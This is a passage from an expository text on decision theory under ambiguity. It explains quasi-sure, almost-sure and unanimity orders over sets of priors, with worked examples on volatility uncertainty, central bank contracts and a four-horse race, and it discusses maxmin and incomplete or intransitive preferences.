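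### What makes the volatility set nondominated

The size of a disagreement about ordinary probabilities does not show whether a set is dominated. Volatilities of 20% and 20.001% give almost the same probabilities for any range of year-end prices, but the two priors are mutually singular. One measure dominates all the priors with densities between 0.5 and 2, even though two of them can assign probabilities of 1/6 and 2/3 to the same event.

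Whether one measure can dominate the set depends on how many volatilities are allowed. If the volatility must be a whole number of percent from 10 to 30, there are 21 priors, and their average dominates them. Allowing every rational number in the range still gives a countable set, which is therefore dominated. A realised variance of exactly 0.05 is then a polar event, because it requires a volatility of √0.05, or about 22.4%, which is irrational. If every real number in the range is allowed, that event has probability one under one of the priors.

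The result also depends on observing the whole path. With 252 closing prices, the squared changes estimate the variance only to within about 0.0036, but volatilities of 20% and 20.001% differ in variance by 0.000004. Every volatility between 10% and 30% gives the daily changes a joint normal density that is positive everywhere, so all the priors agree on which events involving closing prices are null. For payoffs that depend only on those prices, the quasi-sure order is therefore an ordinary almost-sure order.

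Klein and Köstenberger describe the same contrast for repeated observations. A finite sample from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance gives a dominated set of priors, but an infinite sample does not, because its long-run averages determine the mean and variance. For a coin of unknown bias, the set is dominated for any fixed number of tosses, because there are only finitely many outcomes. It is not dominated for an infinite sequence of tosses, because the long-run share of heads determines the bias, so each bias has its own set of sequences.

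### A measure with the right null events that is not a probability

There is always some measure whose null events are exactly the polar events, even if no probability measure will do. Liebrich and colleagues construct one by adding up all the priors. For an event *A*, this sum is

*μ*(*A*) = sup { *P*₁(*A*) + … + *P*ₙ(*A*) : *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ are distinct priors in the set }.

The sum is zero exactly when every prior gives *A* probability zero. The quasi-sure order is therefore always the almost-everywhere order of this one measure, under which *X* is at most *Y* if *X* exceeds *Y* only on an event of measure zero. Liebrich and colleagues note that this approach has proved useful in statistics but is rare in mathematical finance.

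The sum of the central bank's two priors gives the state space measure 2, and dividing the sum by 2 gives their average. The sum of infinitely many priors gives the state space infinite measure, so dividing by a constant cannot turn it into a probability measure. Some infinite measures can still be turned into one by reweighting. The real line has infinite length, for example, but it splits into countably many intervals of length 1. Giving one interval a weight of 1/2, another 1/4, another 1/8 and so on produces a probability measure with the same null events as length. A measure is σ-finite if the state space splits into countably many events of finite measure.

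The sum of the priors in a nondominated set is never σ-finite, because if it were, the same reweighting would produce a probability measure that dominated the set. For the point masses, the sum counts the points in an event, so only finite sets have finite measure, and countably many finite sets cannot cover the interval from 0 to 1. So when mathematicians say that a set has no dominating measure, they mean that it has no dominating probability measure, or equivalently no σ-finite one.

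Some standard results fail without σ-finiteness. If a σ-finite measure dominates a probability measure, the Radon–Nikodym theorem gives the probability measure a density, a function whose integral over each event is the event's probability. The counting measure on the interval dominates the uniform distribution, since its only null event is the empty one, but the uniform distribution has no density with respect to it. The uniform distribution gives every point probability zero, so a density would be zero at every point, and the interval would have probability zero instead of one.

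Burzoni and colleagues conclude that the quasi-sure order of a nondominated set is more incomplete than any almost-sure order. If a probability measure *Q* gives every polar event probability zero, as every prior in the set does, then any two payoffs ranked by the quasi-sure order are ranked the same way almost surely under *Q*. But because the set is nondominated, some event *A* is null under *Q* and not polar. Under *Q*, a contract that pays $2 if *A* occurs and nothing otherwise almost surely pays less than one that always pays $1. The quasi-sure order does not rank these two contracts, because neither *A* nor its complement is polar.

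## Which payoffs can be compared and which cannot

Two payoffs *X* and *Y* are incomparable in the quasi-sure order exactly when neither {*X* > *Y*} nor {*Y* > *X*} is polar. By definition, *X* is at most *Y* exactly when {*X* > *Y*} is polar, and *Y* is at most *X* exactly when {*Y* > *X*} is polar. Each event is either polar or not, so there are four possible cases, and the contracts on the central bank's decision include an example of each.

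| {*X* > *Y*} | {*Y* > *X*} | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polar | Polar | *X* and *Y* count as equal | *X* = F, *Y* = G |
| Polar | Not polar | *Y* ranks strictly higher | *X* = F, *Y* = K |
| Not polar | Polar | *X* ranks strictly higher | *X* = K, *Y* = H |
| Not polar | Not polar | Incomparable | *X* = F, *Y* = H |

It is often easy to prove that *X* and *Y* are incomparable, because this takes only one prior under which *X* pays more with positive probability and one under which *Y* does. A proof that *X* is at most *Y* has to cover every prior.

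### Risk under one prior and conflict between priors

A single prior can make two payoffs incomparable if it gives positive probability to each one exceeding the other. Under the inflation prior, the bank holds its rate with probability 1/4 and raises it with probability 3/4, so a contract that pays $1 after a hold and one that pays $1 after a raise are incomparable under this prior alone. This can happen even when the probabilities are known. For example, a $1 bet on heads and a $1 bet on tails are incomparable for a coin known to be fair.

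In other cases, the two payoffs can be ranked under each prior, but their order under one prior is the reverse of their order under another, as with F and H under the recession and inflation priors.

If *X* and *Y* are incomparable, neither {*X* > *Y*} nor {*Y* > *X*} is polar, so each event has positive probability under some prior. If a single prior gives both events positive probability, the pair involves risk under that prior. Otherwise, every prior gives at least one of the events probability zero and so ranks the pair. The priors then conflict, because one ranks *X* strictly higher and another ranks *Y* strictly higher.

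The difference affects how further information can help. If economists established that inflation was coming, they could drop the recession prior, and F would rank above H. The contracts on a hold and a raise would still be incomparable. To choose between them, someone has to wait for the bank's decision or use a rule that weighs the possible gains against each other.

Sets of priors that differ in this respect can produce the same order. The average of the two priors gives both a raise and a cut positive probability, so it leaves F and H unranked on its own. Adding it to the set doesn't change the order, but the pair now involves risk under one prior. The same method works for any incomparable pair *X* and *Y*, by averaging a prior that gives {*X* > *Y*} positive probability with one that gives {*Y* > *X*} positive probability. If the set is dominated, a single mixture leaves every incomparable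 pair unranked; otherwise, different pairs need different mixtures.

### When the order is complete

The almost-sure order of a prior *P* is complete if and only if *P* gives every event probability 0 or 1.

Suppose the order is complete, and let *A* be any event. A $1 bet on *A* pays more than a $1 bet against *A* if *A* occurs, and less if it does not. Since the order ranks the two bets, either *A* or its complement must have probability zero, so *P*(*A*) is 0 or 1.

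Now suppose that *P* gives every event probability 0 or 1. For any two payoffs *X* and *Y*, the events {*X* > *Y*} and {*Y* > *X*} are disjoint, so they cannot both have probability 1. At least one therefore has probability 0, so the order ranks the pair.

A prior of this kind leaves no risk. For any payoff *X*, the probability that *X* is at most *c* jumps from 0 to 1 at a single value of *c*, so *X* almost surely equals that value. Ranking payoffs then means ranking numbers, which is always possible. The usual example is a point mass.

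With two or more priors, the quasi-sure order is never complete. If *P* and *Q* are different priors, there is an event *A* with *P*(*A*) ≠ *Q*(*A*). The two probabilities cannot both be zero or both be one, so neither *A* nor its complement is polar. Bets of $1 on *A* and against *A* are therefore incomparable, even if *P*(*A*) is 0.5 and *Q*(*A*) is 0.500001.

A complete quasi-sure order requires a single prior with no risk. The order is usually incomplete because of risk within a prior, and a single fair coin is enough to cause this. Adding priors can make more payoffs incomparable, but it cannot make incomparable payoffs comparable. Only when every prior is free of risk does the incompleteness come entirely from having several priors. For example, if one prior makes a raise certain and another makes a cut certain, each gives a complete order on its own, and payoffs are incomparable only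 when the two orders conflict. The pointwise order, which corresponds to the set of all point masses, is incomplete for this reason.

Completeness is also a demanding assumption about people. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, describe a patient choosing between a treatment that would give 20 more years at 70 percent quality of life and one that would give 15 years at 90 percent. They think the patient may have no clear preference. They also quote Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory and found it hard to accept even as a standard for rational choice. In an experiment they cite, about half the subjects behaved as if they could not rank a bet against some lotteries with the same prizes.

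### Comparing a payoff with a fixed amount

Let *X* be a bounded payoff, *m* the largest fixed amount that is quasi-surely at most *X*, and *M* the smallest fixed amount that is quasi-surely at least *X*. Then *X* is incomparable with a fixed amount *c* exactly when *m* < *c* < *M*. If *c* < *M*, then {*X* > *c*} is not polar, because otherwise *c* would be quasi-surely at least *X*. Similarly, {*X* < *c*} is not polar if *c* > *m*.

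For the $90 bet on red from Ellsberg's urn, *m* is $0 and *M* is $90. The bet is therefore incomparable with every amount strictly between them, even though its chance of winning is known to be one third. The bet on black, whose chance of winning is unknown, is incomparable with the same amounts.

Each prior also has its own *m* and *M*, given by its almost-sure order. The *m* for the whole set is the infimum (greatest lower bound) of the priors' *m* values, and the *M* for the whole set is the supremum (least upper bound) of their *M* values. The range for the set can therefore be wide because one prior has a wide range or because the ranges differ between priors.

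For realised variance, all the width of the quasi-sure range comes from differences between priors. The share in this example again has a constant volatility that may be any number from 10% to 30%, and a contract *V* pays its realised variance over the year in dollars. Under the prior with volatility σ, *V* almost surely equals σ². Since σ² is always between 0.10² = 0.01 and 0.30² = 0.09, the events {*V* < 0.01} and {*V* > 0.09} are null under every prior. Both events are therefore polar, so *V* lies quasi-surely between 0.01 and 0.09.

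*V* is incomparable with any fixed amount *c* strictly between 0.01 and 0.09, because *V* is almost surely below *c* under the 10% prior and almost surely above *c* under the 30% prior. If the 20% prior were the only one, *V* would almost surely equal 0.04 and be comparable with every fixed amount.

| Order | Amounts at most *V* | Amounts incomparable with *V* | Amounts at least *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
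| Pointwise order | Up to 0 | All above 0 | None |
| Quasi-sure order, 10% to 30% | Up to 0.01 | Strictly between 0.01 and 0.09 | From 0.09 |
| Quasi-sure order, 15% to 25% | Up to 0.0225 | Strictly between 0.0225 and 0.0625 | From 0.0625 |
| Almost-sure order, 20% | Up to 0.04 | None | From 0.04 |

Neither quasi-sure bound holds in the pointwise order, which takes every possible price path into account. A smooth path has a realised variance of zero, which is below 0.01, and a typical path with 100% volatility has a realised variance of one, which is above 0.09. On some paths, the sums of squared changes do not converge. Epstein and Ji (2011) point out in *Ambiguous Volatility, Possibility and Utility in Continuous Time* that in models where the driving process has no trend, the limit exists with probability one under every prior. The contract can therefore pay nothing on paths where the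 limit does not exist without affecting any quasi-sure ranking.

### How the bounds on variance change with the model

If volatility may vary over the year but always stays between 10% and 30%, the bounds of 0.01 and 0.09 still hold. But a single prior can now be enough to make *V* incomparable with a fixed amount. Suppose volatility is 10% for the first half of the year, then stays at 10% if the price has risen and jumps to 30% if it has fallen. Then *V* is 0.01 after a rise and 0.005 + 0.045 = 0.05 after a fall. If a rise and a fall each have probability 1/2, *V* is incomparable with 0.03 under this prior alone.

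If volatility is constant, traders can learn it from any short stretch of the path, and *V* then becomes comparable with every fixed amount. Some economists therefore object that a sophisticated trader is unlikely to be uncertain about volatility, because frequent prices allow very precise estimates. Epstein and Ji (2013), in *Ambiguous Volatility and Asset Pricing in Continuous Time*, reply that this objection assumes a close link between past and future volatility.

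One example uses a sequence of urns, each holding 100 balls. Drawing a red ball moves the price up, a green ball moves it down by the same amount, and a yellow ball leaves it unchanged. Each urn has as many red balls as green ones and at most 20 yellow ones, but its exact composition is unknown and may differ from urn to urn. The variance of the next move is between 80% and 100% of its maximum, whatever the earlier draws were.

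If volatility between 10% and 30% behaves this way, the range for *V* narrows gradually. Suppose volatility is 20% for the first half of the year, which contributes 0.02 to *V*. The second half will add between 0.005 and 0.045, so *V* now lies between 0.025 and 0.065, a range half as wide as at the start of the year.

The bounds also depend on observing the price continuously. Suppose a contract pays the sum of the squared daily changes in the logarithm of the price over 252 trading days. Under each of the constant-volatility priors, this sum has a positive probability of falling in any given interval of positive numbers, so the contract is incomparable with every positive amount, even under a single prior. For example, with a volatility of 30% and no average growth, the sum exceeds 0.09 about 49% of the time.

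### A million dollars against one cent

The size and probability of a gain or loss don't matter in the quasi-sure order, as long as the event on which it occurs is not polar. Suppose a contract L gains $1 million unless an event *A* occurs, in which case it loses one cent. Suppose also that *A* has positive probability under at least one prior, but no more than one in a billion under any prior. L is then incomparable with zero, even though its expected value is within about a tenth of a cent of $1 million under every prior.

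The opposite contract, −L, loses $1 million unless *A* occurs, in which case it gains one cent. It is also incomparable with zero and with L, so the quasi-sure order alone gives no reason to choose L over −L.

This looks absurd, but the order has to suit people with very different attitudes to risk. Burzoni and colleagues point out that if a payoff is at least as good as zero for every risk-averse person who maximises expected utility, under every prior, then it is quasi-surely nonnegative. L fails this test because some risk-averse person would refuse it. For example, suppose someone cares 10¹⁸ times as much about a dollar lost as about a dollar gained, and that *A* has a probability of exactly one in a billion. The possible loss of one cent then counts as much as

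0.01 × 10¹⁸ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁷ dollars

of gains, which is ten times what L offers. Nobody is likely to be this cautious, but the quasi-sure order contains no limit on caution that would exclude such a person.

L ranks strictly above zero only if *A* is polar or there is no loss, so reducing the loss to a hundredth of a cent would not be enough.

### One prior is enough for a strict ranking

*Y* ranks strictly above *X* if *Y* is quasi-surely at least *X* and {*Y* > *X*} is not polar. Swapping *X* for *Y* must therefore have zero probability of a loss under every prior and a positive probability of a gain under at least one prior, though the two payoffs may be almost surely equal under all the others.

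For example, suppose a contract pays $1 if the share's realised variance is exactly 0.04 and nothing otherwise, and each prior fixes the share's volatility at a constant between 10% and 30%. The contract almost surely pays $1 under the 20% prior and nothing under any other. That one prior is enough for the contract to rank strictly above zero.

A stricter rule would require every prior to give the gain positive probability. Under that rule, this contract would no longer rank strictly above zero. Neither would a contract that pays $1 if the central bank raises its rate, because the recession prior gives a raise zero probability. The two rules agree when all the priors have the same null events, as they do when the volatility is known and only the share's growth rate is uncertain.

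Mathematical finance generally uses the weaker requirement. Burzoni and colleagues treat a nonnegative payoff as a relevant gain if it has a positive probability of paying something under at least one prior. The quasi-sure no-arbitrage condition in *Projective functions* (2025) uses the same requirement. If a trading strategy that starts from zero wealth quasi-surely cannot lose money, it must quasi-surely end with zero. Such a strategy violates the condition if it has a positive probability of a gain under even one prior.

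### Is it more incomplete than any almost-sure order?

Burzoni and colleagues wrote in their working paper that, for a nondominated set, the quasi-sure order is "more incomplete than any almost sure ordering". Karni and Vierø propose a definition of "more incomplete" that can be used to test this claim. One order is more incomplete than another if it leaves unranked every pair of payoffs that the other leaves unranked, and possibly others. Some orders cannot be compared in this way, because each ranks a pair that the other does not.

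If a probability measure *Q* gives all polar events probability zero, it ranks every pair of payoffs that the quasi-sure order ranks. When the set of priors is nondominated, *Q* also ranks other pairs. In the volatility model, for example, some value *v* of the realised variance between 0.01 and 0.09 has probability zero under *Q*. Under *Q*, a $1 bet that the realised variance will be exactly *v* almost surely pays no more than a $1 bet that it will not. The quasi-sure order does not rank these bets, because one prior makes *v* certain and the others rule it out.

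The claim can fail if a measure gives some polar event positive probability. Let *R* be the average of the 20% prior and a measure under which the volatility is 50%. Under *R*, the realised variance is 0.04 or 0.25, each with probability 1/2. The original set allows volatilities only up to 30%, so the event that the realised variance is 0.25 is polar for that set.

| Fixed amount | *V* in the quasi-sure order | *V* in the almost-sure order of *R* |
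|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Incomparable | Higher than the amount |
| 0.06 | Incomparable | Incomparable |
| 0.15 | Lower than the amount | Incomparable |

The quasi-sure order ranks *V* against 0.15 but not against 0.02, and *R* does the reverse, so neither order is more incomplete than the other. Karni and Vierø also measure incompleteness by the length of the range of guaranteed amounts that a person cannot rank against a bet. For *V*, this length is 0.08 under the quasi-sure order and 0.21 under *R*, so the gap is larger under the single probability measure.

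Any measure that gives a polar event positive probability is a counterexample, unless it gives every event probability 0 or 1, in which case its order is complete and leaves no pair unranked. Suppose *R* is not such an exception and gives a polar event *N* positive probability. If that probability is below one, *R* leaves a bet on *N* and a bet against *N* unranked, while the quasi-sure order ranks the bet against *N* higher. If *N* has probability one under *R*, take any event *B* whose probability under *R* is strictly between 0 and 1. A contract that pays $1 if both *N* and *B* occur and one that pays $1 if *N* occurs without *B* are both quasi-surely worthless, so the quasi-sure order treats them as equal, but *R* leaves them unranked.

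The claim is therefore correct for almost-sure orders that respect the set's polar events, but not for every almost-sure order. It also holds only for probability measures, because Liebrich and colleagues construct an infinite measure whose almost-everywhere order is exactly the quasi-sure order. The restriction to measures that respect polar events fits the market model of Burzoni and colleagues, in which every trader's preferences must agree with the common order. A trader who believed in *R* and maximised expected value would pay up to 0.145 for *V*, although everyone else agrees that *V* cannot pay more than 0.09. The 2021 *Econometrica* version of Burzoni and colleagues' paper omits the sentence and describes the common order only as "typically quite incomplete".

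## Ranking by expected value under one prior and under many

The quasi-sure order cannot rank contract L against zero, even though L gains $1 million with only a tiny chance of losing one cent instead. Expected values take the size and probability of gains and losses into account. In the expectation order of a prior *P*, *X* is at most *Y* if

*E*(*X*; *P*) ≤ *E*(*Y*; *P*),

where *E*(*X*; *P*) is the expected value of *X* under *P*. A bounded payoff always has a finite expected value, and one of any two numbers is at least as large as the other, so this order is complete on bounded payoffs.

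The expectation order also preserves every ranking in the prior's almost-sure order. If *X* ≤ *Y* *P*-almost surely, then *Y* − *X* is almost surely nonnegative, so its expected value is at least zero. If *Y* also exceeds *X* with positive probability, the expected value of *Y* is strictly higher.

Some payoffs that are incomparable in the almost-sure order rank equally by expected value. With a fair coin, $1 bets on heads and on tails have the same expected value, although they never pay the same amount. Burzoni and colleagues call a market a risk-neutral world if all its traders rank payoffs by expected value under the same prior, because none of them asks for extra return for bearing risk.

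### When all the priors have to agree

Different priors can give conflicting expectation orders. In the central bank example, H has an expected value of $17.50 under both priors, while F has one of $15 under the recession prior and $25 under the inflation prior. The unanimity order keeps only the rankings that all the priors share:

*X* is at most *Y* if and only if *E*(*X*; *P*) ≤ *E*(*Y*; *P*) for every *P* in 𝒫.

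The economist Truman Bewley introduced the order in 1986 in *Knightian Decision Theory*. He removed the completeness assumption from a standard theory of expected utility, as one way to make Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty rigorous. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2021) compares the priors to a group of experts who each have a veto.

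The unanimity order preserves every quasi-sure ranking. If *X* ≤ *Y* quasi-surely, then *X* ≤ *Y* almost surely under each prior, so each prior gives *Y* an expected value at least as high as *X*'s. If the quasi-sure ranking is strict, the unanimous ranking is too, because some prior gives {*Y* > *X*} positive probability and therefore gives *Y* a strictly higher expected value. The unanimity order also ranks pairs that the quasi-sure order does not, such as L and zero.

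With two or more priors, the unanimity order is still incomplete. If two priors give an event different probabilities, a $1 bet on that event is incomparable with any fixed amount between those probabilities.

Comparing how likely events are may not reveal that two priors differ. Alon and Lehrer (2012), in *Subjective multi-prior probability*, apply the unanimity rule to judgements of which event is more likely, and state that two different priors always disagree about some pair of events. That claim can fail when there are few states. Suppose the only states are rain and no rain, and one forecaster gives rain a probability of 60% and another 70%. They agree on which event in any pair is more likely, but only the second would prefer a bet that pays $1 if it rains to a certain 65 cents.

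Comparing expected values can settle comparisons that involve risk under one prior, as it does for L, but not a conflict between priors. If one prior's almost-sure order ranks *X* strictly above *Y* and another's ranks *Y* strictly above *X*, then *X* has the higher expected value under the first prior and *Y* has the higher under the second. F and H therefore remain unranked. For the same reason, if the share's volatility is constant but unknown, contract *V* on its realised variance is still incomparable with every fixed amount strictly between 0.01 and 0.09.

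### A race with four horses

Four horses run a race, and the state is the number of the winner. Everyone agrees that horses 3 and 4 each win with probability 1/4. Horse 1 wins with a probability *p* that may be anything from 1/6 to 1/3, and horse 2 wins with probability 1/2 − *p*. The priors are therefore

(*p*, 1/2 − *p*, 1/4, 1/4), with 1/6 ≤ *p* ≤ 1/3.

The table compares $1 bets on these horses under three orders.

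| First bet | Second bet | Expectation order, *p* = 0.3 | Unanimity order | Quasi-sure order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse 1 | Horse 1 or 3 | Second higher | Second higher | Second higher |
| Horse 1 | Horse 3 or 4 | Second higher | Second higher | Incomparable |
| Horse 1 | Horse 3 | First higher | Incomparable | Incomparable |
| Horse 1 or 2 | Horse 3 or 4 | Equal | Equal | Incomparable |

The bet on horse 1 has an expected value of *p* dollars, which is between about 17 and 33 cents. The bet that either horse 3 or horse 4 wins is worth 50 cents under every prior, so it always ranks higher than the bet on horse 1. The bet on horse 3 alone is worth 25 cents, which is more than *p* dollars at *p* = 1/6 and less at *p* = 1/3, so whether it ranks above the bet on horse 1 depends on the prior.

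The quasi-sure order does not rank the bet on horse 1 above or below either of the other two bets. Every horse has a positive probability of winning, so only the empty event is polar and the quasi-sure order is the same as the pointwise order. The bet on horse 1 pays more than either of the others if horse 1 wins, but less than either if horse 3 wins.

Two payoffs can have overlapping ranges of expected values and still be comparable in the unanimity order. For example, a contract that pays 90 cents if horse 1 wins and 40 cents if horse 3 wins has an expected value of 0.9*p* + 0.1 dollars. This ranges from 25 to 40 cents, which overlaps with the range for the bet on horse 1. But the comparison has to use the same prior for both payoffs, and at each *p* the contract is worth 0.1 − 0.1*p* dollars more than the bet, which is always positive.

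Karni and Vierø prove that, under this kind of preference, the lotteries a person cannot rank against a bet have winning probabilities that span a range as long as the gap between the bet's highest and lowest probability of winning. For horse 1, the gap is 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6. In the quasi-sure order, the bet is incomparable with every $1 lottery that is independent of the race and has a chance of winning strictly between 0 and 1.

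### Bewley's representation and its axioms

Bewley's result identifies the preferences that have this form when people care about expected utility rather than expected money. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, prove a version that also covers infinitely many states. The alternatives are acts, which give a lottery with known odds in each state. A mixture of two acts gives, in each state, the first act's lottery with some fixed probability and the second act's lottery otherwise. The axioms are:

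- *Preorder.* Every act ranks at least as high as itself, and rankings carry over along a chain.
- *Monotonicity.* If *f* gives a lottery at least as good as the one *g* gives in every state, then *f* ranks at least as high as *g*.
- *Continuity.* If mixtures of two acts rank at least as high as a third act for a sequence of weights, they still do at the limit of those weights. The same holds for "at most as high".
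- *Nontriviality.* At least one act ranks strictly above another.
- *Completeness for known odds.* The person can rank any two acts that each give the same lottery in every state.
- *Independence.* The act *f* ranks at least as high as *g* exactly when a mixture of *f* with any third act ranks at least as high as the same mixture of *g* with that act.

Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there are a utility function *u*, which is not constant, and a nonempty, closed and convex set *C* of probability measures such that *f* ranks at least as high as *g* exactly when

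*E*(*u*(*f*); *P*) ≥ *E*(*u*(*g*); *P*) for every *P* in *C*.

The preferences determine *C* uniquely and *u* up to the choice of a zero point and a unit. The measures in *C* need only be finitely additive. If the person can rank every pair of acts, *C* contains only one measure, and the theorem gives ordinary expected utility.

The fifth axiom rules out doubts about taste. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) gives the example of someone who cannot choose between two insurance policies. They may not know how likely they are to fall ill or how much risk they are willing to bear. Bewley's model describes doubt about likelihood with several priors, while an older model by Robert Aumann describes doubt about taste with several utility functions. Other economists have combined the two by requiring agreement for every pairing of a prior with a utility function.

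For money payoffs, averages of the amounts can replace mixtures. The quasi-sure order then satisfies all six axioms, with utility equal to money, so it must be a unanimity order, usually for a larger set of measures than the original priors.

### The quasi-sure order as a unanimity order

Let 𝒬 be the set of all probability measures that are absolutely continuous with respect to (dominated by) some prior in 𝒫. For bounded payoffs, the quasi-sure order of 𝒫 is the unanimity order over 𝒬.

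- *A quasi-sure ranking is unanimous across 𝒬.* Suppose *X* ≤ *Y* quasi-surely. Take any *Q* in 𝒬 and a prior *P* that dominates it. The event {*X* > *Y*} is null under *P* and therefore under *Q*. So *X* ≤ *Y* holds *Q*-almost surely, and the expected value of *X* under *Q* is no larger than that of *Y*.
- *If the quasi-sure ranking fails, unanimity across 𝒬 fails too.* Suppose *X* is not quasi-surely at most *Y*. Some prior *P* then gives {*X* > *Y*} positive probability. Conditioning *P* on that event gives the measure

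*Q*(*A*) = *P*(*A* ∩ {*X* > *Y*}) / *P*({*X* > *Y*}).

Every null event of *P* is null under *Q*, so *Q* belongs to 𝒬. Under *Q*, *X* exceeds *Y* with probability one, so *X* has the higher expected value. Both expected values are finite because the payoffs are bounded.

In the race, conditioning any prior on a win by horse 1 gives a measure in 𝒬 under which that win is certain. Under this measure, the bet on horse 1 is worth $1 and the bet on horse 3 or 4 is worth nothing, so the ranking shared by all the priors does not hold across 𝒬. Since every horse can win, 𝒬 contains every probability measure on the four states, and the agreed odds for horses 3 and 4 no longer affect the ranking.

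The second part of the proof only needs measures that come from conditioning a prior on an event. So *X* is quasi-surely at most *Y* exactly when, under every prior, *Y* has at least as high an expected value as *X*, and still does after conditioning on any event with positive probability under that prior. A ranking that all the priors agree on may no longer hold after conditioning. For example, someone who learns that neither horse 3 nor horse 4 won will wish they had bet on horse 1.

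Better information about the odds can add rankings to the unanimity order without changing the quasi-sure order. Gilboa and colleagues state that, when two sets of measures each include all mixtures and limits of their members, one set's unanimity order contains all the rankings of the other's exactly when the first set lies inside the second. If trainers established that *p* was at most 1/4, the bet on horse 3 would rank unanimously at least as high as the bet on horse 1. The quasi-sure order would not change, because the same horses could still win.

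### Choosing when the order gives no answer

The main objection to any incomplete order is that people often have to choose between alternatives it does not rank. For example, a visitor to the race may have to choose between the bets on horse 1 and horse 3, which the unanimity order does not rank. The quasi-sure order ranks even fewer bets.

Bewley's answer is to assume inertia, meaning that people give up the status quo only for something they prefer. In *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences* (Bewley 2011), they change only if the change raises the expected payoff under every distribution in their set. Someone who owns the bet on horse 1 or the bet on horse 3 will not swap it for the other. A person without a bet will buy the one on horse 1 only for less than about 17 cents, and its owner will sell it only for more than about 33 cents, so they do not trade at 25 cents.

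Inertia also prevents a series of swaps from leaving people worse off. Without it, someone might swap a $1 bet on horse 3 for a $1 bet on horse 1, and then swap that for a 90-cent bet on horse 3. The order ranks neither pair, but the person ends up with 10 cents less if horse 3 wins and gains nothing otherwise. With inertia, people accept only swaps that raise the expected value under every prior, so a series of swaps cannot lower it under any prior. In a simple portfolio model, Karni and Vierø find that people with more incomplete preferences react less to changes in security prices, and that their holdings are harder to predict.

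However, inertia does not help the visitor, who has to choose between two new bets and has no status quo to keep. It also lets two people with identical priors and tastes choose differently only because they started with different bets.

### Completing the ranking with maxmin

Another answer is to extend the unanimity order to a complete one. The maxmin rule from Ellsberg's urn does this by comparing each bet's lowest expected utility. With utility equal to money, this is about 17 cents for the bet on horse 1 and 25 cents for the bet on horse 3, so the visitor should bet on horse 3.

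Maxmin never reverses a unanimous ranking, because if *Y* is worth at least as much as *X* under every prior, then the lowest value of *Y* is at least the lowest value of *X*. But maxmin can turn a strict ranking into a tie. For example, the bet on horse 1 is worth at least 1/6 of a dollar under every prior and more under all but one, yet maxmin ranks it equal to a fixed payment of 1/6 of a dollar.

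Maxmin also violates independence. The bets on horse 1 and horse 2 are each worth 1/6 of a dollar under maxmin, while a single bet that pays if either horse wins is worth 1/2. Any prior that gives one of these horses a lower chance of winning gives the other a higher chance, so holding both bets removes the uncertainty about *p*.

Many other complete rankings extend the unanimity order, including those given by each prior in the set and by weighted averages of the priors. Gilboa and colleagues therefore look for conditions that single out maxmin. They describe a person by two rankings. A choice is objectively rational if the person can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the person that it is wrong. The objective ranking satisfies the axioms for the unanimity order and may be incomplete. The subjective ranking describes what the person eventually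 chooses. It must be complete and satisfy the first four axioms, but it needs to satisfy independence only for mixtures with acts that give the same lottery in every state.

They defend this weaker condition with an example. Suppose there are two states, and a person who knows nothing about their probabilities is indifferent between betting on the first and betting on the second. A fair coin toss between the two bets wins with probability 1/2 in either state, whereas mixing the first bet with itself leaves the uncertainty unchanged. So the person can reasonably prefer the coin toss to the first bet, although full independence would require indifference.

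Two further conditions connect the rankings:

- *Consistency.* If *f* is objectively at least as good as *g*, it is also subjectively at least as good.
- *Caution.* If an uncertain act is not objectively at least as good as an act with known odds, the person subjectively ranks the act with known odds at least as high.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that all these conditions hold exactly when the same set of priors and the same utility function describe both rankings, the objective one by unanimity and the subjective one by maxmin.

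A fixed payment of 15 cents is worth less than the bet on horse 1 under every prior, so by Consistency the person takes the bet. The bet is worth less than 20 cents at *p* = 1/6, so it is not at least as good under every prior, and by Caution the person ranks the 20 cents at least as high. The same reasoning applies to any amount below or above 1/6 of a dollar, so the person must value the bet at exactly that amount, which is its lowest expected value under any of the priors.

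Consistency is hard to reject, since it only requires people to accept what others can prove to them. Caution is a much stronger assumption, and Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that it is extreme. Without it, the person may apply maxmin to a smaller set of priors. If the subjective ranking must satisfy full independence, that set contains only one prior. A visitor who settles on *p* = 0.3 bets on horse 1, and nobody can prove that this is a mistake. The objective ranking therefore limits the person's choices but usually does not determine them.

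Burzoni and colleagues liken the common order in their market model to the objective ranking, and each trader's complete preferences to the subjective ranking. If the common order is the quasi-sure order, it restricts traders less than the unanimity order would. A trader may then prefer a bet on horse 1 to one on horse 3 or 4, even though the bet on horse 1 has a lower expected value under every prior.

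A choice may also be weak evidence of what is good for the person. Nielsen and Rigotti argue that someone with incomplete preferences can choose when they have to, but that economists should not automatically use that choice to judge the person's welfare. On this view, it is useful to know when two options are unranked, because a choice between them is poor evidence of preference.

### Giving up transitivity

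Preferences in Bewley's model are transitive but can be incomplete. In 2011, Lehrer and Teper studied justifiable preferences, in which one act is at least as good as another if at least one prior gives it an expected utility at least as high. These preferences are complete, because any single prior ranks every pair, but they are not transitive. For example, 20 cents is at least as good as the bet on horse 1, because the bet is worth less than 20 cents at *p* = 1/6. The bet is at least as good as 30 cents, because it is worth more than 30 cents at *p* = 1/3. But 20 cents is not at least as good as 30 cents.

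Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study a more general class that includes both Bewley's preferences and justifiable ones. We can think of a person in their model as having several advisers, each with a set of priors. Two tests are available for the claim that *X* is at least as good as *Y*:

- *One firm adviser.* At least one adviser finds *X* at least as good under all of that adviser's priors.
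- *No firm opposition.* Every adviser finds *X* at least as good under at least one of that adviser's priors.

Suppose one adviser thinks that *p* is between 1/6 and 0.30, and another thinks that it is between 0.20 and 1/3. Each adviser has some priors that favour the bet on horse 1 and others that favour the bet on horse 3. The firm-adviser test therefore fails in both directions, and the no-opposition test succeeds in both.

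Nakamura and Yanagita prove that the complete preferences in their class are those under which a claim holds if it passes either test, so the bets in the example count as equal. They also consider a weaker form of transitivity, which rules out only chains like the one from 20 cents to 30 cents, in which comparing through an uncertain act reverses the ranking of two acts with known odds. Under preferences that satisfy this weaker condition, a claim holds only if it passes both tests, so the bets are incomparable.

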